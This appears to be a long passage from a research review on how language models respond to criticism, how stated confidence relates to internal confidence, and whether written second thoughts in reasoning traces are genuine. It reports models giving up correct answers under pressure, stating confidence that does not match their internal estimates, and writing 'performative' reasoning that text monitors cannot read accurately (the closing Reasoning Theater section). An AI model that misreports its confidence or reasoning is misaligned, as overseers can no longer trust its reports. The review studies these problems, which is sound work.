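Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with every answer. Average resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations, although in people, reflecting on an opinion and feeling sure of it can make it harder to change. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 points on average. On hateful language, Qwen 2.5-7B's resistance fell from 61.1% to 4.9% under the basic arguments. There were large exceptions, such as Mistral 7B, whose resistance rose from 4.7% to 28.1% on medical questions.

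The researchers suggest that asking for a score may bring out doubt that would otherwise stay hidden, or that the extra task may make it harder for a model to hold on to its answer. They didn't test either explanation. Every argument in the experiment was for a wrong answer, so the results don't show whether asking for a score also made the models easier to correct when they were wrong. Still, adding "and state your confidence" to a review prompt can affect whether a model keeps its answer.

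### Changes of tone and changes of fact

All these experiments count changed answers. A report on a set of results can also keep its conclusion and become much gloomier, and Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, scored the two kinds of change separately. They gave a model a fixed summary of a study's results and one of four instructions:

- describe the results neutrally
- be completely honest and objective
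- be "as brutally critical as possible" and look only for weaknesses
- search persistently for any sign that the results are meaningful

None of the instructions asked the model to say anything false. The harsh one closely resembles "Find problems with your answer", although it concerned the user's study rather than the model's own work.

There were also four sets of results. The first contained a real effect. In the second, an apparent effect was due to confounding and disappeared once the analysis accounted for response length. The third came from a large study that found no effect, and the fourth from a study that found none but was too small to rule one out. The model wrote 30 reports for each of the 16 pairings, 480 in all. A language model judge compared each report with the correct interpretation and recorded whether the factual conclusion had changed and whether the tone had. Each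 cell of the table gives the percentage of reports with a changed factual conclusion, then the percentage with a changed tone.

| Results | Neutral | Honest | Brutally critical | Seeking significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 97 / 100 | 3 / 47 |
| Confounded effect | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 13 |
| No effect, large study | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 7 / 100 | 0 / 90 |
| No effect, small study | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 70 / 100 | 100 / 97 |

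The harsh instruction changed the tone of at least 83% of reports whatever the results were, but its effect on accuracy depended heavily on the results. With the confounded effect, the model wrote in a darker tone but still drew the right conclusion every time. With the real effect, it abandoned a correct conclusion in 29 of 30 reports. It did so by casting doubt on the real result, for instance by pointing to the sample size or to how similar the effect was across tasks, rather than by inventing a null result. A reader could not have told the two sets of reports apart by tone alone.

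When instructed to search for significance in the small study, the model mostly declined to claim a positive finding, but it called the result a clean null, which the data couldn't support either. All 30 reports counted as factually wrong for that reason, compared with one of 30 under the neutral instruction.

Balani and Panda's summary oversimplifies their results. They write that factual errors were concentrated in two cells, but a third cell reached 70%. They also write that the confound almost entirely blocked both kinds of change, but the tone still changed in 83% of the harsh reports. The label "tone-only" is supposed to apply only when the conclusion is correct, yet the judge gave it to nearly all the reports whose conclusions it had marked wrong. The table's second figures therefore show how often the tone changed, whether or not the facts did too. The paper doesn't name the model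 tested or the model that judged it, so readers can't tell which other models the percentages might apply to.

### Confident explanations and human readers

A critique's wording may also mislead the people who read it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one case each, with a picture, a moral question about it, and a model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They then made the wording hedged ("might", "perhaps") or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"), or left it neutral.

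| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, but it had no measurable effect on how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. So asking readers whether a confident explanation had persuaded them would not have revealed the drop in error reporting.

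These percentages seem to include sound explanations, where reporting an error is a mistake. Readers found fault with 15.5% of the sound explanations and with 39.4% to 69.0% of the flawed ones, depending on the flaw. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for missing steps, which readers already found hardest to notice, so confident wording probably hid some real errors. Readers who missed a flaw trusted the system almost as much as readers of sound explanations did.

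In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) studied single factual claims instead of explanations. A language model rewrote each claim in five styles, for example with an appeal to authority or in sensational language, and people judged whether the claims were true without looking anything up. Across 2,400 judgements, style affected how often people accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones. The evidence for the effect on false claims was not strong (p = 0.038), and finding an effect for false claims but no clear effect for true ones doesn't establish that style affects the two differently. People who said they knew the topic well were more confident and accepted more false claims.

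Neither experiment used critiques. A confident false critique would probably also get less scrutiny than a hesitant one, though nobody appears to have tested this. A developer who skims transcripts of a critique-and-revise loop is in much the same position as Park and colleagues' readers.

### From outside criticism to self-critique

Nearly all the wordings in these studies came from a user, a researcher or another assistant. No published experiment seems to take a model's critique of its own answer, reword it in several tones while keeping the objection the same, and give each version back to the model. The closest experiments change who appears to be speaking, or add a phrase to criticism from outside the model.

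Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other versions, they also repeated the statement, character for character, as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. Llama 3.3 70B never openly rejected a false statement that appeared only in its own reasoning, but it rejected 86.7% of those that also appeared as memory entries. GPT-4o's rejection rate rose from 40% to 90% when the statement also appeared as a user message. The increase was significant in 10 of 12 settings, with 30 problems in each.

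Part of the increase could come from repetition, because the version with no outside speaker contained the false statement only once. In another test on one model, putting the repeated statement in brackets or tags produced some of the effect, and adding the role label increased it. The study also counted open rejections of the false sum rather than right answers, and the models often reached the right answer without mentioning that sum.

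One comparison in the same study does vary the wording, giving the false statement either alone or after the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts in reasoning traces. Adding "Wait" led to fewer rejections of the statement in eight of the 12 settings and more in only two. Most of these differences were small, but a word associated with reconsideration evidently doesn't always make a model reconsider more.

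A phrase that presupposes an error can have a larger effect. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) compared critiques that told the model "you previously evaluated incorrectly" with critiques that left this out. With the phrase, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 89.4% of its wrong answers and lost 6.1% of its right ones. Without it, the model corrected 55.9% and lost none. The critiques in the two conditions also came from different sources, so the phrase may not explain the whole difference. Another model corrected about 93% of its wrong answers with or without the phrase, which seems only to have made it lose right answers (14.3% of them).

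How well the experiments with outside critics apply to self-criticism depends partly on where a developer puts the critique. Many loops paste it into a new message, where the model may treat it much like criticism from a user, and in that case the experiments are a fair guide. They are a weaker guide if the critique stays in the model's own turn. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that most models trust a user's assertions more than their own, which suggests that a self-critique would have less influence. But their own experiment found that models rarely challenge what they have already written, so a false critique might be more likely to go unchallenged.

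The argument for giving weight to a claimed source is the one that applies least well to self-criticism. A user who writes "I measured it" may have measured the fence, but a model that writes "I recalculated and got 10" has access only to the conversation and its own weights. Unless the recalculation appears in the text, where someone can check it, the phrase is little better evidence than "obviously".

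## What stated confidence reports and what moves it

In the fence exchange, the model gave up a correct answer and then put its confidence at 98%. It produced that figure the same way it produced the answer 10, by predicting the next token. A user will probably read the 98% as the model's estimate of its chance of being right, but it takes an experiment to find out whether such figures are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and whether criticism can change them without good reason.

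### Three measures of confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it, either in words ("almost certain") or as a number. This works with any chat model, but the persuasion experiments suggested that asking can make a model easier to argue out of its answer.

Token probabilities give a second measure of confidence. Suppose the model has written "The number of posts is" and gives "11" a probability of 0.70 and "10" a probability of 0.25. By this measure, its confidence in 11 is 0.70, even if it would state a different figure when asked. The measure works best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. A longer answer can have a low probability just because it could be worded in many other ways. These probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

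The third measure is repeated sampling. If the model answers the fence question 20 times with random sampling, and the answer is 11 in 15 of those runs, its confidence in 11 is 0.75. This takes 20 calls, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain. For a one-token answer, sampling only estimates the token probability. The sampled frequency can differ from the token probability when the model reasons first, because each run may follow a different line of reasoning.

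The three measures need not agree. After a critique, the model's stated confidence could fall from 98% to 60% while the probability it assigns to the token "11" stays at 0.70, which would be a performed update.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a model states 90% for ten answers, of which seven are right, and 60% for ten others, of which six are right. It is well calibrated on the second group and 20 points overconfident on the first. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE),

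$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total, and the last term is the gap between the group's accuracy and its average confidence. Here the ECE is $\tfrac12 \times 0.20 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 0.10$.

A model can have a perfect ECE and still be no help in finding errors. The model in the example got 13 of 20 answers right, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 65% every time. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the model in the example scores only 0.55.

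Now suppose the model criticises its answers and lowers every 90% to 70%. The ECE falls to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.55, because the model lowered its confidence in the seven right answers in that group by as much as in the three wrong ones. Better calibration after self-critique therefore does not by itself show that the model found any errors.

### An adviser with a known accuracy

It is hard to say how far a critique should lower confidence when nobody knows how reliable the critic is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, avoided this problem by telling the model how accurate its adviser was. In the first turn, the open model Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The second turn repeated the question and asked for a final answer, with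 three things varied:

- The model's first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx".
- Advice from another language model named the same option, named the other option, or was blank.
- The prompt put the adviser's accuracy at 50%, 60% and so on up to 100%.

That makes 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each. The researchers filled in the advice each condition required instead of using a real adviser.

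By replacing the answer with "xx", researchers can ask the model the question without showing it what it chose, which is impossible with people. The model has no memory of the exchange beyond the text it is given, but the researchers still have a record of its first answer and its confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues took that confidence from token probabilities. A model gives each option a raw score $x_i$, and the confidence in option $i$ is

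$$\text{confidence}_i = \frac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ makes the probabilities less extreme when it is above 1. The researchers chose 3.3 for Gemma because it gave the best calibration on 40,000 separate questions. If two options' raw scores differ by 4, confidence is 98% at $\tau = 1$ and 77% at $\tau = 3.3$. The experiment can therefore show changes in Gemma's internal confidence, but not what percentage Gemma would have stated.

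Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Both figures are averages over very different kinds of advice, so interpreting them requires a benchmark for how much each kind should have affected the answer.

### How far the advice should move a rational reasoner

Suppose the model's confidence in option b is 0.80, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses a. If b is correct, the adviser had a 30% chance of choosing a. If a is correct, the chance was 70%. Bayes' rule then gives

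$$P(b \mid \text{adviser chooses } a) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.30}{0.80 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

The model should keep b and be less sure of it. If the adviser had chosen b, the model's confidence should have risen to about 0.90. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than chance and shouldn't change the model's answer or its confidence.

According to the prompt, the adviser was trained on the same dataset as the model, so a careful reader might give its objection less weight, expecting it to share some of the model's mistakes.

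The table compares Gemma's final confidence in its first choice with the benchmark. A positive gap means Gemma was too confident in that choice, and a negative gap means it wasn't confident enough.

| Advice | First answer | Changed answer | Gap from benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | hidden | about 12% | 0.00 |
| Blank | visible | 0% | +0.21 |
| Same option | hidden | near 0% | +0.05 |
| Same option | visible | 0% | +0.09 |
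| Other option | hidden | 85.0% | −0.30 |
| Other option | visible | 39.2% | +0.09 |

The 12% is calculated from the published averages. With no advice and no visible answer, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly what it should have been, so the two-turn format itself did not distort it.

Opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows when its first answer was hidden. Agreement raised it only 1.095 times as much, which is close to correct. In the worked example, confidence should fall by 0.17. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it from 0.80 to about 0.37, and the model would switch to a. (The ratio is an average over many cases, so this is only an illustration.)

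This imbalance breaks the martingale property. The adviser in the example will agree with the model 62% of the time and disagree 38% of the time. A rational reasoner's gains and losses in confidence would cancel out on average, but with Gemma's two ratios, the model would lose nearly ten points of confidence on average just by consulting the adviser.

Gemma also didn't follow the rule of switching only for a more accurate source. With its answer hidden, it switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 0.77 for a 50% adviser, 0.92 for a 60% adviser and 0.96 for a 70% adviser. The first threshold is the hardest to defend, because the prompt described 50% accuracy as random chance. Gemma went abruptly from nearly always switching just below each threshold to mostly keeping its answer just above it.

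### How a model can be both stubborn and easily shaken

Users complain that chat models stick to their mistakes, and also that they give in as soon as someone objects. Kumaran and colleagues explain this with two separate effects. A model becomes more confident in its answer when it sees that answer, and it loses too much confidence when it receives opposing advice.

The first effect is clearest when the advice is blank. In that case, Gemma's confidence rose by about 0.21 when it could see its first answer, and it never changed that answer. Seeing the answer gave it no reason to be more confident, since it had chosen the answer using probabilities it could compute again from the same question.

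Even when the answer was visible, Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence twice as far as it should have, after subtracting the boost from seeing the answer. In the worked example, the boost would add 0.21 and the doubled fall would subtract 0.34, leaving confidence at 0.67. This is close to the correct 0.63 only because the two errors nearly cancel. Someone who tested only this condition could wrongly conclude that Gemma's confidence changes about as much as it should in response to objections.

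GPT-4o's tendency to keep its first answer didn't cancel out its tendency to give in to objections. When it could see its first answer and the advice was blank, it changed its answer in 0.7% of cases. When the advice named the other option, it changed its answer in 83.8% of cases, and its final confidence in its first choice was 0.25 below the benchmark.

Two other models showed some of the same behaviour. Gemma 3 27B overweighted opposing advice even more than the smaller Gemma, by a factor of 3.40 when its answer was hidden. OpenAI's o1-preview changed its answer in 42.6% of cases with the first answer hidden and 18.1% with it visible, but its confidence couldn't be compared with the benchmark because its token probabilities weren't available. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. All these models are now old, and the questions offered only two options and no room for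 reasoning.

The researchers also tested whether the stubbornness came from Gemma simply copying its visible answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own correct one, so it must have been processing the question again.

In a test more relevant to self-critique, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, and Gemma's tendency to stick with a visible answer disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the tendency is specifically one toward consistency with the model's own answers. But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which the original prompt didn't say about Gemma's own answer, and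 this may account for part of the difference.

They suggest that training on human preferences may cause the oversensitivity to objections, but they didn't compare models with and without that training. Ordinary sycophancy doesn't fully explain the pattern, because a model that simply deferred to others should also have given too much weight to agreement.

It is unclear which of the two effects would dominate in self-critique. Once a critique has proposed 10 as the answer, the conversation contains two answers from the same model, so a tendency towards consistency could favour either. If the model treats the critique as outside advice, it may give that advice far too much weight.

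### How a model arrives at a stated figure

Most users see only a model's stated confidence, and until recently researchers knew little about how models produce it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested two possibilities. A model might work out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer. Or it might form an estimate as it finishes the answer, store it in its activations, and retrieve it later.

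Most of the tests used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, followed by a request to choose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't reflect the request that follows. If those activations affect the rating, the model must have formed some estimate before it read the request.

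The researchers calculated the difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. Making the same changes one token later had no effect.

The line break might have stored the content of the answer rather than confidence in it, so they also took the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them after a high-confidence answer to a different question. The confidence rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swapping activations between two high-confidence answers caused some disruption but no comparable fall.

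The model produces its rating at the last token of the prompt. When the researchers blocked this token from drawing on the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. With a short prompt, cutting its link to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. With the original, longer prompt, cutting that link did nothing, probably because the estimate could still reach the last token through the tokens in between. The evidence that the model stores an estimate and later retrieves it is good, but the stored estimate is probably not the only source of the rating, because when the researchers scrambled the answer and restored only the line break, about a quarter of the lost confidence came back.

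The stored estimate also contains more than token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together explained only 10% of the variation in the ratings. The activations at the line break explained another 38%. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Still, the average token probability was slightly better than the stated rating at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

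In these tests, the confidence rating came right after the answer, with no critique in between. Results can differ when a model writes more text. In Magistral Small, which writes a reasoning trace, information about confidence was spread through the trace, and erasing the activations at the line break no longer disrupted the rating.

Kumaran and colleagues also say that they didn't test small changes of wording, or instructions to respond "uncertainly" or "confidently". This matters for self-critique because an apologetic critique might lower the stored estimate, a real change in internal confidence, or it might affect only the last step, in which the model turns the estimate into words. The user would see the same lower figure in both cases.

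### Identical reasoning with different scores

Irrelevant text can change stated confidence even when the reasoning stays the same. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) took reasoning traces that Qwen3-32B had written for 500 mathematics problems and removed the last 64 tokens from each trace. They then asked the model how confident it was in the partial solution. The trace followed either the problem alone, the problem preceded by a passage from Shakespeare's plays, or a conversation about other problems. The table gives the share of traces that received the highest possible confidence score.

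| Where the model wrote the trace | Problem alone | 128 tokens of irrelevant text | 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text | After other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| With irrelevant text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| After other problems | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

Each row contains the same reasoning in four settings, so the reasoning can't explain the differences within a row. The scores depend partly on the reasoning, since traces written for the problem alone did best in every column. But their lead over traces written with irrelevant text shrank from 20.8 points to 5.0 when the model gave its score after 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

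The experiment doesn't show which setting produced the more accurate scores. Many of these problems are easy for models (a much smaller one in the same study solved 95% of them), so the higher scores may have been more accurate. Still, Shakespeare has no bearing on whether a solution is right, and a developer who compares confidence scores from short and long conversations could easily mistake an effect of length for a difference in reliability.

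Irrelevant text also made the model less likely to check its work. When Rodionov and colleagues had it rewrite the missing 64 tokens, it finished reasoning in 21% of cases when given only the problem and in 46% after 16,000 irrelevant tokens. The word "Wait" appeared half as often with the irrelevant text.

In another test, the researchers forced a check by adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to finished traces written with irrelevant text in front of the problem. Gemma 4 31B then scored 68.3% on olympiad problems when the irrelevant text stayed and 71.8% when they removed it. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.5% and 69.3%, a difference small enough to be chance.

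### Supporting, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) measured confidence in all three ways after giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o evidence that supported the right answer, conflicted with it or belonged to a different question. Each cell of the table gives the average stated confidence, then the accuracy.

| Model and questions | No evidence | Supporting | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
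|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 85.1% / 67.0% | 94.3% / 84.1% | 82.7% / 57.2% | 71.4% / 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 74.0% / 7.8% | 99.8% / 95.1% | 93.1% / 2.3% | 76.5% / 6.6% |
| GPT-4o, science | 92.5% / 73.0% | 98.6% / 91.5% | 87.5% / 67.5% | 86.1% / 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 92.4% / 24.0% | 99.1% / 97.0% | 88.3% / 16.5% | 89.0% / 19.5% |

Supporting evidence raised both confidence and accuracy. Conflicting evidence had less consistent effects, and across the datasets it significantly lowered only GPT-4o's stated confidence. On arithmetic, conflicting evidence made GPT-3.5 much more confident while reducing its already tiny number of right answers.

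Kim and colleagues interpret this as a departure from Bayesian reasoning, but their measure allows another explanation. The model stated its confidence in whatever answer it gave after reading the evidence, so if a false worked solution led GPT-3.5 to a new wrong answer, high confidence in that answer would be mistaken but not inconsistent. The adviser experiment avoided this problem by measuring confidence in the model's first choice even when the model abandoned it.

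Irrelevant evidence mostly lowered stated confidence here, whereas text from Shakespeare raised it in the reasoning experiment. The tasks were very different, but the type of text may also matter. Kim and colleagues' irrelevant passages usually came from the same field as the question, so a model could mistake them for relevant ones. When the passages came from a different field, confidence and accuracy moved back towards their levels when the model was given no evidence.

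They also varied how reliable the evidence seemed while keeping the right answer in it. For example, one version cited an authoritative source and the other an anonymous online post. More reliable-looking evidence raised confidence measured by asking the model or by repeated sampling, but not confidence measured by token probabilities. So researchers using different measures could reach opposite conclusions about whether a source affects a model's confidence. Stated confidence could also rise while accuracy fell, since both models gave more right answers with the less credible source when they had to state a confidence figure.

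### Confidence before and after self-critique

In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured stated confidence before and after self-critique. Four open models, two of them reasoning models, answered questions and stated their confidence. The researchers then prompted them to recheck the question and their reasoning for ambiguities or gaps, and to revise both the answer and the confidence. The models did this five times, with all earlier rounds in their context.

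On factual questions, calibration became worse on average, and confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics, both improved slightly. Accuracy showed no notable gain. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how little self-critique helped on three of the tests:

| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.628 | 0.630 |
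| Several facts combined | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.612 | 0.603 |
| Mathematics | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

Qwen got 37.8% of the mathematics problems right at first, so a calibration error of 0.609 means its average stated confidence was about 99%. After it criticised its own reasoning, its stated confidence was still about 98%, and it still got more than six in ten problems wrong.

Whether confidence rose or fell depended on the model. Over the five rounds, Llama became less confident on all three tests that Zong and colleagues plotted, while Qwen became more confident. The two reasoning models were generally steadier. If we can predict which way confidence will move just by knowing the model, the movement can't depend only on errors that the critiques found. A steady fall may still help a model that starts out overconfident, just as lowering every 90% to 70% helped in the invented example.

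The critiques may not have caused all of this drift, because the models also had to state their confidence six times with their earlier figures in view. Asking another group of models for the same six figures, but no critiques, could separate the two effects.

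## Whether written second thoughts match a change inside the model

Reasoning models often criticise their own work without being asked, and their traces contain many remarks such as "Wait" and "let me double-check". Such a remark may mean that the model has become less sure of its answer, as readers will naturally assume, or it may be a performed update, in which only the words change. The text gives a first clue, because it shows whether the answer changes after the remark.

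### Successive answers in one trace

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models working on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model listed every line in each trace that gave an answer to the problem, right or wrong. People checked 426 of these candidate answers and accepted 94%. The text between one candidate and the next counted as a reflection, which a program classified by comparing both candidates with the answer key.

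| Candidate before | Candidate after | Effect of the reflection |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | confirms the answer |
| wrong | same wrong answer | confirms the answer |
| wrong | right | repairs the answer |
| wrong | different wrong answer | swaps one error for another |
| right | wrong | spoils the answer |

If a trace on the fence problem proposed 11, then 11 again, then 10, the first reflection would confirm the right answer and the second would replace it with a wrong one.

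Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous candidate answer, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The study shows the share that changed a right answer to a wrong one only in a chart, but these can't have outnumbered the corrections, because every model's final answers were more accurate on average than its first candidates. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, and the models used between 17% and 48% of their tokens on reflection.

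Kang and colleagues conclude that reflections rarely correct anything. This is true of reflections overall but misleading about wrong answers, because most first candidates were already right. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2% for its first candidate to 97.4% for its final answer, which is about two-thirds fewer errors. On the much harder 2024 AIME problems, accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 82.1%.

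Some of the apparent repairs on MATH500 may be extractor errors, since the model will seem to correct itself if the extractor mistakes an intermediate result for an answer. Stopping the model at its first candidate answer avoids most of this problem. When a small detector did this with Qwen3-8B, average accuracy over the five sets fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, with 30% fewer tokens. On MATH500, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the number of errors more than doubled. The text after the first answer therefore improves accuracy somewhat, but the test doesn't separate the effect of expressing doubt from that of the new calculations that often follow.

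The team also tried to teach two models to correct errors by training them on traces in which Qwen3-8B had corrected an error, mixed in varying proportions with traces that only confirmed right answers. The trained models corrected a wrong candidate answer about 4% to 6% of the time, whether the traces with corrections made up all of the training data or none of it.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined the checks that reasoning models ran after reaching an answer in mathematics traces. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections changed the format of the answer, not the reasoning behind it. QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected none of its wrong answers and made three right answers wrong. Most checks largely repeated the earlier reasoning.

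Useful checks were rare, and in them the model identified the cause of its error. In one geometry trace, the model had calculated an area of 81 for a triangle that was supposed to contain a quadrilateral with an area of 288. It traced the error to its coordinates, which it had taken from the code for a drawing that wasn't to scale, and started again. Chen and colleagues found that in many other traces the model started again without identifying what had gone wrong. They also report that a newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored itself more effectively, so the figures for R1 and QwQ may not hold for newer models.

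*Know When to Stop* (2026) uses the term "answer drift" for traces that reach the right answer at some point but end with a wrong one. Repairs can outnumber such losses. *REIN* (2026) describes a system that reflects on a draft and may decline to answer. Reflection repaired 82 of its 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of its 2,454 right ones (0.9%). Because about 77% of the drafts were right, reflection could raise accuracy only if the repair rate was more than about 3.3 times the loss rate. It was about 12 times the loss rate.

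Traces can also change direction before they reach any answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million traces from small Qwen and Llama models at many points during training. They looked for places where a model gave up one strategy for another, often after a phrase such as "Wait... let's re-evaluate". Such shifts occurred in about 6.3% of traces, didn't become more common with training, and were usually associated with lower accuracy. These results count against reading the shifts as moments of insight, but they don't show that the shifts did harm, since a model is more likely to change strategy on a problem it is failing to solve.

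### Checks that confirm an answer

A check can confirm the first answer without being just for show. A recount of the fence posts that comes to 11 again supports that answer, because the recount could have given a different number.

A check that confirms the model's first answer is just for show only if its text describes something that didn't happen, such as a doubt the model never had. A model that writes "Let me double-check" claims only that it will check, and it may then do so. Counting changed answers can't show whether a check was real, because a check can raise the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.97 without changing its answer. The count is also the same whether the model actually recounts or just writes "Yes, that's correct" without checking. Comparing how often checks approve wrong answers with how often they approve right ones is more informative.

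In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied self-affirming reflections, which they define as redundant steps that affirm earlier content, often after a correct step. They used a language model to find such steps in R1-Distill-1.5B's solutions to 500 problems. This detector was right 80.6% of the time on a test set labelled by people.

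Like other reflections, self-affirming ones often began with "Wait", but the model gave their first word a lower probability. When Liu and colleagues restarted the model from the point where such a reflection began, it sometimes reflected again and sometimes went straight on with the solution. If a model was about as likely to continue as to write "Wait", the word may have appeared largely by chance in sampling, so it is poor evidence that the model had found a problem.

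### Finding the answer before the text gives it

A model can write very similar text whether it settles on an answer at the start of a long trace or reaches it at the end. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

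At many points in each trace, they estimated the model's final answer in three ways:

- An attention probe read the activations. It learns which tokens so far to weight most heavily and gives a probability for each option.
- Forced answering cut the trace short and made the model choose a letter at once, much as Lee did to get first answers.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and named the option that the model seemed to have settled on, or "N/A" if the text gave no sign. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

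The probe has to combine information from many tokens. An ordinary probe that read one token at a time predicted R1's final answer on MMLU 31.9% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the attention probe. A probe with enough capacity might work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the model, so the researchers also trained one on random labels. It scored 28.2%, close to chance, which suggests that the successful probe was finding information already in the model.

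On MMLU, the probe and forced answering both did well from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could name an answer. The researchers call reasoning performative when a model has become strongly confident in an answer and goes on writing without revealing it. To measure this, they divided each trace into 20 equal parts and compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose:

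$$\text{performativity} = |\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}|$$

Each $\Delta$ is the slope of a smoothed accuracy curve, and the published figure is an average over questions and parts of the trace. Suppose the monitor's accuracy climbs steadily from 20% to 95% over a trace while the probe's climbs from 80% to 95%. The slopes are 0.75 and 0.15, so the measure is their difference, 0.60. If both climb at the same rate, the measure is zero.

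| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's text changed at about the same time as its activations on the hard questions, but later than them on the easy ones. This contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS, and the GPQA figure for that model is less reliable because the probe, trained on MMLU questions, correctly predicted the model's final GPQA answers only about half the time.

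The measure compares rates of increase, so a low figure can occur even when the text leaves something out. For example, it would be zero if the probe stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant margin. A high figure doesn't necessarily mean that the doubt in the text is feigned. In one MMLU trace, about the phrase "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in one option before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times with no change in the probe. Most of that text explains an answer the model had already reached, and only the remark about needing to recall the term comes close to a performed update.

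Still, someone who reads only the trace can be wrong about when the model settled on its answer and how firmly. Boppana and colleagues warn that a monitor that sees only the text may lag behind the model's internal state or misrepresent it.

### How often a confident model writes "Wait"

Expressions of second thoughts are a better test of whether reasoning is performative than long explanations are. The text monitor marked any backtracking, sudden realisations or reconsiderations in each trace. According to the paper's abstract, these second thoughts occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief.

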